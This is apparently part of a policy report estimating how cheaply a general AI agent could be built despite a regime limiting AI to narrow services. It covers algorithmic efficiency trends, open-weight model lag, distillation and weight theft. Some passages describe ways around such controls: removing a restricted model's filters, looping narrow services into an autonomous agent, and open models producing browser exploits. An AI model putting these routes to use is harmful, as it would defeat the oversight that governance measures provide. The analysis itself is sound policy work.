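The usual starting point is a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. It covers only pre-training, the initial stage of learning to predict text. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports their finding that the compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months. This means it fell by a factor of about 2.7 a year, usually rounded to 3. Their original interval for the halving time was 4.5 to 14.3 months, which corresponds to a yearly factor of about 6 to 2. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still gives a range of 2 to 6, citing a 2024 study. With updated data, however, Ho's interval for the same study has widened to between 1.5 and 64.

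In *The Price of Progress* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues instead tracked how much users pay to run models that reach fixed scores in science, competition mathematics and software engineering. To remove the effect of companies cutting their profit margins, they looked separately at *open-weight models*, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. After allowing for hardware that improved by a factor of about 1.3 a year, they attributed a further factor of about 3 a year to better algorithms.

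*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* treats the match between this figure and the pre-training figure as agreement between two measurements. The match may be partly a coincidence, because a model can become cheaper to run without becoming cheaper to train. For example, developers often train a small model that is cheap to run on the outputs of a large one, but someone still has to pay to train the large model.

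Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, made the estimate most favourable to the critics. He fitted trend lines to models from 2023 to 2025, using Epoch's compute figures and an index of ten benchmarks from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On the median line, the computing needed fell 16-fold a year, while a weighted average gave 57-fold. He expected the true rate to be about 20-fold a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

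| Estimate | Evidence | Yearly reduction | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Language models from 2012 to 2023, pre-training only | 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
| *The Price of Progress* | Prices of running open-weight models | 3× | Depends strongly on the score chosen |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main method | Statistical model, mostly pre-training | 6× | 2× to 50× |
| The same paper, direct lines | Cheapest models at each level | 10× | 2× to 400× |
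| Scher, 2025 | Cheapest models at each level, 2023 to 2025 | 16× (median), 57× (weighted mean) | 2× to 200× around his own guess of 20× |
| Ho, February 2026 | Judgement from all the evidence, including post-training | 10× | 2× to 50× |

If better methods and data cut the compute needed by a factor of 3 each year, the reduction over three years is a factor of 27, compared with 8,000 if the yearly factor is 20. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates of the yearly factor from 3 to 60. It warns that even a steadily falling limit on training compute would probably stop working if one consumer chip were enough to train a dangerous model.

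Ho's estimate of 10 rests on judgement, and he says he might give a different number on another day. Individual cases give it some support. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b did much better than GPT-3 on a broad knowledge test with the same training compute, which suggests a gain of 2 to 5 times a year. Post-training would add to this. Ho cites an estimate that early reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, brought a roughly tenfold gain on some science and mathematics tests. In late November 2026, Epoch AI's list of its work on the subject, *AI software progress*, included no later piece devoted to a new overall estimate.

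### The argument over Scher's estimate

A critic argued that Scher's number came mainly from Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. Their developers had used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods, the critic said, so any later model that matched them would look like a breakthrough. The critic proposed measuring catch-up with such models separately from catch-up with the more efficient GPT, Claude and Gemini models.

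When Scher reran the analysis without the two models, the weighted average fell from 57 to 44 and the median stayed at 16. The critic conceded the main point but noted that removing essentially one model, Grok 3, still made a noticeable difference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same band of scores about a week after Grok 3 with far less estimated compute, and nobody thinks software improved that much in a week.

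The critic also complained more broadly that the method gives very different answers. Scher's main lines ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year. On one line with only three models, removing one could lower the rate to about 1.2-fold or raise it to about ten-million-fold. Scher replied that he had no confidence in any one value, but that most of the lines still fell faster than 3-fold a year. The critic agreed that 3-fold was too low a rate for catch-up.

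Scher also compared two models from the Chinese developer Qwen, released about seven and a half months apart. The newer one scored higher with about one-eleventh of the training compute, which would be a reduction of roughly 46-fold a year. But it was a reasoning model and wrote about seven times as much text to complete the tests. Scher estimates that running them cost about $38 instead of $3.40, an 11-fold increase. Scher considers this a minor concern for catastrophic risk, since even the higher sum is small compared with what a dangerous actor could spend. That seems right for a short task such as writing malware, but less obviously so for an agent that has to run for months.

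Scher and the critic both ended with forecasts. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored 65.9 on the Artificial Analysis index in September 2025, after an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP of training. Scher predicted that a year later, the least compute needed to train a model that scores at least 65 would be about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP. The critic predicted 3 × 10^23, with an 80 percent interval from 6 × 10^22 to 10^24. These are reductions of 20-fold and 13-fold, so the two forecasts were close despite the long argument.

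The forecasts' deadline has passed without a clear result. Artificial Analysis has changed its index, so a score of 65 no longer represents the same level of ability. A fair test would run the index's old benchmarks on the following year's small models and would need a reliable compute figure for each model. The critic expected even a fair test to overstate real catch-up, because developers had another year to train for the benchmarks.

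A sensible middle estimate of the catch-up rate is a factor of about 10 a year. A factor of 3 is a reasonable low estimate, because it leaves out most post-training, and 20 is a reasonable high one. The evidence doesn't rule out rates somewhat beyond either end.

### Gains that grow with the size of the run

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that better software probably helps some builders more than others, which none of these rates accounts for. They set out to identify the inventions behind the efficiency gains estimated in the 2024 study, whose rate implies that language models became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023.

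Researchers took a small modern language model, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to predict text equally well. Most components made little difference. A newer formula inside the network's units raised efficiency by 17 percent, and newer schedules for adjusting the speed of learning raised it by less than 5 percent. Multiplying the separate results for four improvements suggested that a model without them would need 3.43 times as much compute. When the researchers reversed all four together, the model needed only 1.33 times as much, apparently because old components work better with other old components.

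Experiments with training runs of different sizes revealed much more of the gain. They compared the transformer, the network design behind today's leading language models, with the LSTM, an older design that reads text in sequence and carries a running memory. The transformer was 6.3 times more efficient in runs of about 10^15 FLOP and 26 times more efficient at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. It is therefore a *scale-dependent improvement*, a method whose gain grows with the size of the training run.

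If a power law connects those two points, every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the transformer's advantage by about 2.6. Gundlach's team fitted its own curves and extended them to the largest runs. They also included the 2022 Chinchilla correction to how developers divide compute between a bigger model and more text. In total, they accounted for a 6,930-fold gain from 2012 to 2023, or a factor of 2.23 a year, for developers who kept up with the largest runs. Scale-dependent changes made up 89 percent of that gain on a logarithmic scale.

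This finding means that the historical rate of software progress can reflect growth in model size as well as new inventions. If researchers had invented nothing after the transformer, developers would still have trained larger models every year, the transformer's lead over the LSTM would still have widened, and a statistician could have recorded this as steady software progress. Gundlach's team calculates that a series of ever-larger modern models improves by 63 percent a year when compared with LSTMs, but has a constant twofold advantage when compared with ordinary transformers.

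Adopting the transformer reduces the compute needed to reach a given capability only once. Further reductions require new inventions or better data. The historical rate of reduction is therefore a poor guide to how much further the compute needed for a general agent will fall after developers have adopted all the methods they know.

The extrapolation is a serious weakness. The experiments stopped at around 10^18 FLOP, and below 10^17 for LSTMs, so the figures for 10^23 FLOP extend the curves across at least five powers of ten. Researchers have also spent far more effort tuning transformers than LSTMs, and better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap. The team didn't test changes in data or post-training, so its rate of 2.23 is compatible with Ho's 10, though those changes would have to account for a large difference.

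### What this means for a builder with few chips

Very small builders have gained less from new algorithms. At 10^18 FLOP, the results of Gundlach's team imply an efficiency gain of about 155-fold between 2012 and 2023, or 1.58 times a year. Gundlach later found a similar rate, about 1.6 times a year since GPT-2 in 2019, with the data and model size fixed. He based this estimate on a public contest to train a small language model to a set accuracy as fast as possible on eight H100s. Some of the winning methods may work only on small models, so the contest is an imperfect guide to larger ones.

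But "small" here means a scale like 10^18 FLOP, which one H100 at 40 percent utilisation can perform in about 42 minutes. The run of 10^24 FLOP priced earlier at about $2 million is larger than the 2 × 10^23 FLOP that Gundlach's team uses for the computing frontier of 2025, so a mid-sized firm could get the full benefit that the team measured. Scale dependence offers some protection against a hobbyist but much less against a company with a few hundred chips.

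The computing needed would be a stronger barrier if a general agent required methods that work only in much larger training runs. Ho suggests that training models to reason would probably have been a waste of time at the size of GPT-2, but became very important at the size of GPT-4. The methods still missing for a general agent may also depend on scale. If they help only at 10^27 FLOP, a builder with 10^24 FLOP gains little from reading about them.

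*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a simple model in which a better algorithm raises capability only while its user has enough compute to exploit it. In this model, progress would eventually stop if compute stopped growing. But the paper adds that large developers have looked for methods that suit large runs, and that researchers with a fixed supply of chips might learn to make better use of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent.

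In Mertens and colleagues' data, developers of smaller models tended to use compute more efficiently, perhaps because they could repeat and refine their experiments more easily, but the relationship was not statistically significant. The differences between individual models were much clearer. Within the same company, and after allowing for release date, a model near the top of the range used its compute 41 times as efficiently as one near the bottom. A small builder who finds or copies an unusually efficient training recipe could therefore skip several years of average progress.

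### Better data or better algorithms

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes (2026) argues that the usual yearly rates of algorithmic progress combine very different things. He credits improvements to the learning algorithm since the transformer with less than a tenfold efficiency gain from 2018 to 2026, or about 30 percent a year. Methods for handling longer texts also matter, but he can't quantify their effect. Software that makes better use of a particular chip can yield only limited gains. He treats better data separately and sets aside changes such as reasoning, which give models new abilities and are hard to measure as efficiency gains.

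Byrnes uses this breakdown to question a higher estimate from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who guessed in 2025 that algorithmic gains had reached about 4 times a year. Byrnes suspects double counting. If a company buys more chips, loses utilisation because they communicate poorly, and then fixes the problem, its engineers may record the fix as an efficiency gain, even though the training cost per useful FLOP has only returned to its earlier level. Byrnes says he has never trained a language model, and Amodei has seen unpublished methods that Byrnes has not.

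One of Byrnes's examples resembles the situation of a small builder. OpenAI spent about $43,000 on computing to train GPT-2 in 2019. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy later matched GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests with nanochat, a small open project whose training run cost $73. The cost fell about 600-fold in seven years, or 2.5-fold a year. That total is solid, but Byrnes's breakdown of it is only a plausible guess, in which cheaper hardware contributed a factor of 6, better learning algorithms 5, better use of the chips 2.5 and better data 8.

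Readers objected that Byrnes relied too heavily on the handful of methods that Gundlach's team had tested. One listed more than a dozen newer methods from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot. Gundlach replied that his paper covered only the period up to mid-2023 and that he considered several of the newer methods important. Another reader argued that any measure of efficiency should include reasoning training, because it lets a small model match a larger one that lacks it. That reader is right about the cost of reaching a general agent, because a builder cares about the total cost, however the savings are classified.

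Beren Millidge goes further than Byrnes, arguing in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that better data explains most of what people call algorithmic progress. Early developers trained on raw web pages, while later ones filter the text heavily, pay experts to write examples, and use existing models to generate more. Patel and Han (2026) tested part of this claim in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. Using up to 10^19 FLOP, they trained small models with different combinations of published model recipes and public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. Switching from the 2019 data to the 2025 data cut the compute needed for a given test score 12-fold, and switching recipes between the same years cut it 3.7-fold.

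Together, the newest recipe and data cut the compute needed by only 1.57 times a year, or about 15-fold over the six years, while multiplying their separate gains would give 44-fold. Patel and Han call the two kinds of improvement mostly independent because their effects on test scores roughly add up, but the savings in compute clearly overlap. Their tests were also fairly easy, and mostly multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. A collection rich in scientific papers, legal opinions and computer code did badly on them, which may reflect the choice of test more than the collection's quality. Based on attempts to reproduce GPT-2, Gundlach guesses that better data alone cut the compute needed by only 2 to 4 times over a similar period.

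Even so, better data probably helps a builder with few chips more than better methods do. A small model has limited capacity, so it benefits from having junk removed from its training text. A large model can absorb more of the junk, and heavy filtering may leave it short of text. The improved collections that Patel and Han used are public, so one group's work on cleaning web text lowers the cost for everyone who downloads the result.

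This source of savings may not last, because most of the collections in the experiment are selections from the same archive of web pages, and builders can filter a fixed archive only so far. The alternative is new material, which is expensive. Leading developers spend billions of dollars on expert-written examples and practice tasks for their models, and they have no reason to publish them. A latecomer can pay for similar material, or try to get much of its value by training on the answers of a model already trained on it.

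## General models already released or copied from others

A builder who gets hold of a trained general model pays only to adapt and run it. Training xAI's Grok 4 would cost about $950 million at late-2026 rental prices. In January 2026, less than seven months after Grok 4 came out, the Chinese developer Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K2.5, which scores slightly higher than Grok 4 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a scale that combines results from many tests. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, about one eighty-sixth of Grok 4's total. That training run would cost about $11 million, but anyone can download the weights for free.

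The contrast with Grok 4 is unusually large because xAI probably used its compute inefficiently. Epoch also calls its compute figure for that run speculative. GPT-5 scores about two points higher than Kimi K2.5 and took roughly eleven times as much compute, though its compute figure is also speculative. None of these models is a general agent, so $11 million is not the price of one. But if a narrow-services regime began today, such models would already be on private computers, and a rule about future training runs would not remove them.

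### How far released models trail the best closed ones

Epoch AI measured how far open-weight models lag behind the leading model. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not clearly better. To allow for uncertainty, it recalculated the scores many times from resampled test results and counted the open model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. The average lag was four months, or six months if the open model's best-estimate score has to be strictly higher. The average gap was 8 ECI points, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found a lag of three months and a gap of 7 points from January 2023 to October 2025.

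Both figures probably understate the true lag. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them harder for the public ones. Closed developers also keep some of their best models private, and Epoch can't score a model that outsiders haven't tested. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its work on the subject, reports that open-weight models trail by about seven months on one of Epoch's less familiar tests, which involves reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

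*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, directly measures one dangerous skill, hacking, in two Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. On 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. V4-Pro matched a closed model released five months before it. Most of the open models AISI tested in 2025 had trailed by six to ten months.

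The gap was wider on a longer exercise, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that the model must plan and carry out alone. It would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier, while V4-Pro did worse than a closed model that had not been among the leaders seven months before. AISI gives this result less weight because it has only a few such exercises. AISI also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it can't sustain a long plan. A general agent would need the ability to sustain a plan more than it would need hacking skill.

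AISI's result may not carry over to the newest closed models. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen, and AISI does not predict how soon open models will match them. By October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* ranked the newer GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models on Epoch's index of hacking ability, six to seven months behind the leaders. On 3 December, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the proprietary frontier and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. These measures differ too much to show a trend, but they put the best released models about three to seven months behind the best models on sale.

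That is very little time for a strategy meant to gain decades. If the leading companies stopped today, outsiders would probably match most of what those companies now sell within a year. AISI also stresses that release is permanent. Once other people have copied a model's weights, the developer can't withdraw them, monitor their use, or stop anyone from removing the safeguards.

It is uncertain whether companies will keep releasing open models. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に 「最高性能のオープンモデルはほぼ中国発」の理由*, a Japanese account of an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, describes a growing delay between announcing a model and releasing its weights, increasingly for commercial reasons. Meta, once the best-known American publisher of open models, kept its Muse Spark closed. But a Chinese state fund of about $8 billion helps support Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, which publish many of the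 strongest open models. A regime might persuade some of these companies to stop, but it would still have to deal with the models they have already published.

### What it takes to run them

The strongest released models need a small data centre or a rented share of one. RedMonk considers Kimi K3, the predecessor of Kimi K3.1 Pro, too large to run on one's own machines in practice. The largest version of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max has 2.4 trillion parameters. Compressed to 0.54 bytes per parameter, it takes up about 1.3 terabytes. The weights alone need 17 H100 chips, which have 80 gigabytes of memory each. Three standard servers with eight chips each leave room for the model's working memory. At $2.74 per chip-hour, those 24 chips cost about $66 an hour, or $580,000 a year, and they can handle many requests at once. Alibaba's licence restricts commercial use of this version, but that is unlikely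 to deter someone already willing to break a rule against building general agents.

Smaller models need much less hardware. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single gaming card costing under $2,500, Nvidia's RTX 5090, could run models that matched the best of 6 to 12 months earlier. The average lag was about seven months on tests of science and general knowledge, and about twelve months in a contest where people vote for the better of two answers. In late November 2026, Epoch AI still listed this as its latest estimate for consumer hardware.

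Tuning for tests also inflates small models' scores. If conversations are fairly short, as Epoch assumed, the card can hold a model of about 40 billion parameters. A reasoning model that writes 20,000 tokens per answer needs more working memory, which would cut the limit to roughly 25 billion parameters. An agent that works for days has to keep track of far more than 20,000 tokens, or repeatedly summarise what it has done.

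Qwen 3.8-Max also comes in a version with 27 billion parameters, about one ninetieth as many as the largest version, which is small enough to run on a gaming card if conversations stay short. Anson Ho of Epoch would be "pretty surprised" if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad abilities. Models that run on gaming cards will probably continue to match the test scores of last year's leading models, but not all of their abilities.

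### Training on a stronger model's answers

A builder can reduce the cost of training a new model through *distillation*. The new model, called the student, is trained to imitate a stronger model's answers to a large number of questions. The builder then doesn't have to find out by expensive trial and error what a good answer looks like. In an older form of the technique, the student is also trained on the probability that the stronger model, the teacher, assigns to each possible word. Researchers at the company Hugging Face used this form in 2019 to make DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the performance of Google's BERT on a set of language tests with 40 percent fewer parameters.

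Ho asks in Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) whether companies with little computing power can keep up by using the leaders' work. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Ho doubts that such companies can out-invent the leaders, who can run more experiments and who pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does.

Copying published ideas helps more. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release, and several developers built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one. But the leaders can copy ideas from their followers too. And a follower that learns a method on the day of its release still has to complete a training run, which may take three months, while the leaders keep improving.

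Distillation helps followers more than leaders, and Ho considers it followers' best hope. DeepSeek distilled its reasoning model R1 into several smaller models from Alibaba. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, R1 scored 71.5 percent, a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8. Scores dropped much less on a set of mathematics problems, where R1 scored 97.3 percent and the smallest model scored 83.9. Distillation therefore appears to reduce compute several-fold on the science test and more than a hundredfold on the mathematics test. It can save far more compute for a builder who wants only one narrow skill than for one who wants general competence.

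There is less evidence on general competence. Olmo 3, an open model whose training included some distillation, beat the best open models of its size on several tests with one-sixth as much training text, but other improvements contributed to that result. Ho guesses, with low confidence, that distillation gives a severalfold gain in efficiency across a broad range of skills but does not make up for a tenfold disadvantage. Getting the data is not the main difficulty, since about 4 billion tokens can be enough to distil R1. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on answers from its model Claude, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from conversations with it.

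Ho asks whether followers can keep up with leaders who are still advancing. Critics of a narrow-services regime have less to show, because a builder outside the regime only has to reach one fixed level of capability, however late. Cutting compute severalfold would help that builder even if it never caught up with the leaders. If distillation cut the compute for a training run of Grok 4's size fivefold, the cost would fall from $950 million to $190 million.

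The leaders have some control over distillation because it requires access to the model being copied. They can keep their best models private or sell them only to selected customers. These restrictions don't work for open-weight models, because anyone with a copy can run it privately for as long as they like.

Someone who steals a closed model's weights gets the whole model instead of an imitation, possibly one that its developer judged too dangerous to release. A regime that halts new training runs would still leave such models in storage, so its members would have to guard or delete them. A thief would need enough chips to run the model, but judging by the figures above, dozens might be enough. The lag of open-weight models behind closed ones doesn't protect against theft, because the stolen model could be the best one in existence.

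These routes all spread abilities that already exist. A stolen or downloaded model can do what the original could, and a distilled one can usually do somewhat less. If no leader builds a general agent, an outsider can copy only a starting point, although Ho notes that catching up makes it easier to overtake later. The value of a regime therefore depends largely on how far that starting point is from a general agent.

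### Whether released models are already dangerous agents

By late 2026, released models could do some dangerous jobs cheaply. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before the fixes reached users. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each, and the attacks would have needed only one click from a victim. A person chose the target, and the task was bounded and had a clear test of success, so it was close to a narrow service.

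AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly examined Kimi K3. According to The Decoder, the model helped develop attacks without refusing and outperformed earlier open-weight models. But it trailed the leading American models by a wide margin and failed the hardest levels of a test based on 41 flaws in the engine that runs programs inside the Chrome browser. The Decoder suggests distillation as a possible explanation, which would fit Ho's warning that distilled models may do better on the tests their developers had in mind than on anything else. CAISI similarly judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for hacking at its release, but that it was significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

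The released models look stronger in ordinary work. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding and agentic tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth. By contrast, they say, DeepSeek's R1 of January 2025 got much attention but did no economically valuable work. @IT reports that RedMonk thinks open-weight models became good enough for practical use between April and July 2026. Kimi K3 roughly matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on one general index, but came only tenth on an index of more practical agent work.

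None of these models is a general agent, and neither are the best closed models. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often its agents complete research tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, the rate rose from 23 to 46 percent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for tasks of four to eight hours. The agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 percent at writing the code that runs finished models. If open-weight models were half a year behind on such work, they would have been close to the March figures in the autumn.

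Critics can reply from the same numbers that success on the longer tasks nearly tripled in seven months, and that released models have so far stayed close behind the leading ones. Today's open models may also be more capable than the tests showed, since AISI made no special effort to get the best out of them and thinks it slightly underestimated them. Released models are better described as a starting point that would move closer to a general agent with every month before a regime began.

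### Cheap to adapt, expensive to keep working

Adapting a released model can cost very little. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token of text, so training a model of 32 billion parameters on 4 billion tokens takes about 7.7 × 10^20 FLOP. That is about 530 H100-hours, or $1,500, plus the cost of having a teacher model write the text. This training passes on skills that the teacher already has. A model usually also needs large-scale reinforcement learning to reason well across many settings, and Ho expects followers to have to do that training themselves.

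Running many copies of a model on long tasks is a separate, continuing expense. In October 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of agent work a day at the company's list prices, 62 percent more than in September. A researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth a day. A project with a hundred people at the median rate would pay $88 million a year, enough for several training runs like Kimi K2.5's. List prices include the seller's margin, so someone running an open-weight model would pay less for the same number of tokens.

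Whether AI work is getting cheaper depends on whether one measures the price per token, per answer or per job. Epoch AI found that the price per token at a fixed level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, or at least 3.3-fold a year. But it also reports that the average answer grew 2.2 times longer each year for ordinary models and 5 times longer for reasoning models. If the price per token fell 3.3-fold a year while answers grew fivefold, the average answer from a reasoning model would become about 50 percent more expensive every year. The price of any particular job could still fall, because the longer answers solve problems that earlier models could not.

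It is fairer to compare prices on the same tasks. AISI looked at tasks that both an open model and an older closed one solved every time. Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, compared with $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. So for work easy enough that models could already do it reliably, the price fell by a factor of 2.5 to 45 in about half a year. These are advertised prices, which may not cover the cost of computing. V4-Pro was also by far the cheapest model on the simulated network attack, at about $1.19 per attempt compared with $85 for either Claude model, but it didn't get as far.

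Long tasks are more likely to fail because errors accumulate. Suppose a project consists of ten research tasks in a row, an agent has a 46 percent chance of completing each, and nobody checks its work. If the chances are independent, the whole project succeeds about once in 2,400 attempts. Checking each step and repeating it until it succeeds would waste far less work, since each step would take just over two attempts on average, but the checker has to recognise failure, which is often the difficult part. Running costs are therefore a more serious obstacle to months of unsupervised work than to a single attack on a browser.

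That obstacle is shrinking as well. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the amount of agent work the world's AI chips can support grew 4.6-fold in the year before November 2026, while their computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. So each unit of capacity could support almost 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

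## How narrow services themselves make a general agent cheaper

Outsiders can only download, copy or steal what somebody has already built. Under a narrow-services regime, developers keep training new services, looking for better methods and earning money from the results. Some of this work also makes a general agent cheaper to build, so a regime can reduce how long it lasts.

### Joining services into an agent

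Suppose a regime permits a planning service that breaks a task into steps, a coding service, a search service, and a memory service that stores notes. A short program can join them in a loop. It sends a goal to the planner, passes the first step to the coding or search service, runs the output, stores the result, and requests the next step from the planner. Each service handles one bounded request at a time, but the combined system works toward any goal its owner enters and keeps running as long as the owner pays for the chips.

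Drexler acknowledges this danger in his 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute, where he writes that people could use very advanced services to build general, autonomous systems that modify themselves. He also thinks connected services might come to behave like an agent without anyone intending it. He expects engineers to manage such accidents by testing stable components separately and learning which combinations to avoid, but these methods don't help against someone who assembles an agent on purpose.

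The cost of assembling narrow services into a general agent depends mostly on the planner, since the program that joins the parts costs next to nothing. If the planner covers only warehouse logistics, the assembled system can run a warehouse and little else. Directing months of work in any field takes broad knowledge, a sense of when a result is wrong, and a way to recover from mistakes. A planner with all of these is already most of a general agent. Permitting one general planner therefore lowers the cost of a general agent far more than permitting a dozen bounded services, which lowers it only slightly.

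Services in use also produce training data. Drexler points out that a thousand copies of a system gather experience a thousand times as fast as one, as when self-driving cars in a fleet learn from each other's trips. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents at work at any one time on its most-used internal platform in August 2026. In one day, that many agents produce as much recorded work as a single agent would in 82 years. Records of long jobs, including the failures and corrections, are the kind of data a developer would want for training a system to work without direction.

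*LLMs as a planning overhang*, an essay on an online forum, argues that language models used as tools don't threaten human survival directly but will make later agents more capable, because those agents can use them from the first day. Because researchers will build agents anyway, the essay suggests that it might be better to hasten agents and slow down planning tools, so that the first agents have less to work with. This only makes sense if a regime can't delay agents for long, because otherwise hastening them gives up the time that the regime exists to gain.

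### Whether anyone would prefer the agent

Critics also expect the makers of tools to turn them into agents without outside help. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern argues that systems that only compute answers for people will be less intelligent, efficient and valuable than systems that act for themselves. He reasons that every problem is fundamentally a reinforcement-learning problem, in which a system chooses actions and learns from the results, and that an agent can also learn how to learn.

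Part of this pressure comes from the time that human approval takes. Suppose a job has 500 steps, the system needs ten seconds for each, and a person needs a minute to approve each one. Approvals stretch the job from 83 minutes to nearly ten hours and require somebody to be there the whole time.

Drexler replies that people value an AI system for what it does, such as driving a car, caring for a patient or proving a theorem, and no single job needs every ability. A client who wants something new can turn to the development services. Combining every ability, and the means to extend them, in one self-modifying agent makes it harder to build and much harder to align with human goals, without increasing the range of jobs that AI can do. Drexler concedes that curiosity and old ambitions will still drive some people to try. But he thinks that military and economic competition, which are stronger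 drives, don't in themselves require such agents.

The 2026 market partly contradicted him. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing and running software, made 4.5 percent of all public code changes on GitHub, or about 2.6 million a week. In life sciences, according to R&D World, Anthropic moved within six months from claiming that Claude could help with research to claiming that it could "run the work". This sales pitch isn't evidence that Claude can do it, but it does show what Anthropic thinks its customers want. If Anyone Builds It's *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, a web page that accompanies a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, argues that AI companies in general make their systems more agentic because users want it and it is profitable.

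Drexler could answer, with some justification, that these products are still services. A coding agent takes a bounded job from a client and stops when it is done, and his model always allowed for such agents. He argued against self-modifying agents with open-ended goals of their own, which no company sells. But customers clearly pay for agents that need fewer approvals and can do longer jobs, and each step in that direction leaves less work for an outsider who wants to build a general agent.

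### Narrow by construction and narrow by deployment

A service is *narrow by construction* if its training gave it only the abilities its job needs. It is *narrow by deployment* if its training gave it general abilities and its owner restricts how people use it. Customers may not be able to tell the difference, but someone who stole a model that was narrow by deployment would get its general abilities without the owner's restrictions.

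AlphaFold 2 is narrow by construction. It takes the sequence of a protein's building blocks and predicts the positions of the protein's atoms. DeepMind's 2021 paper reports about eleven days of training on 128 cores of Google's TPU v3 chips, which comes to roughly 3 × 10^21 FLOP, assuming 40 percent utilisation. Other services are narrow only because their operators restrict how a general model is used. An example would be if a firm ran Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K2.5 but let customers use it only to translate contracts.

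| | AlphaFold 2 | Kimi K2.5, sold only as a translator |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Protein sequences and structures | General text and computer code, among other material |
| Training compute | About 3 × 10^21 FLOP | About 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Price at $2.74 per H100-hour | About $6,000 | About $11 million |
| What keeps it narrow | It has no other abilities | Instructions, filters and perhaps some extra training |
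| What a builder of a general agent must add | New data and a complete training run | Mainly the ability to work reliably for weeks without direction |

AlphaFold 2's weights would save the builder of a general agent nothing, because a model of protein shapes can't be adjusted into one that knows law or computer networks. A builder who had the restricted translator's weights would save the whole $11 million, since they could delete its instructions and filters in minutes and undo the extra training with a small training run.

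Such a service therefore already contains most of the work that developers know how to do to build a general agent. How much remains is less certain. If completing months-long tasks reliably requires an undiscovered method, or a training run a hundred times larger, then the translator is only a modest part of a general agent. It would still be a far better starting point than a protein model.

Claude Code shows that a product's purpose can place only loose limits on how people use its underlying model. Anthropic found that people used 17 percent of sessions mainly to operate software, 14 percent to plan or explore, and 13 percent to produce analysis or prose. Many of those sessions presumably still served a software project, so the figures don't prove that people use the product for everything. But the same model did all of this work without needing to be retrained for any of it.

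Even services that are narrow by construction can make general AI cheaper to build, because their developers may invent methods that work elsewhere. Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017 mainly as a better way to translate, and it became the basis of today's general models. Rules that permitted only translation systems would have permitted that research too. Such inventions are rare and hard to predict, whereas a restricted general model saves money for anyone who steals it.

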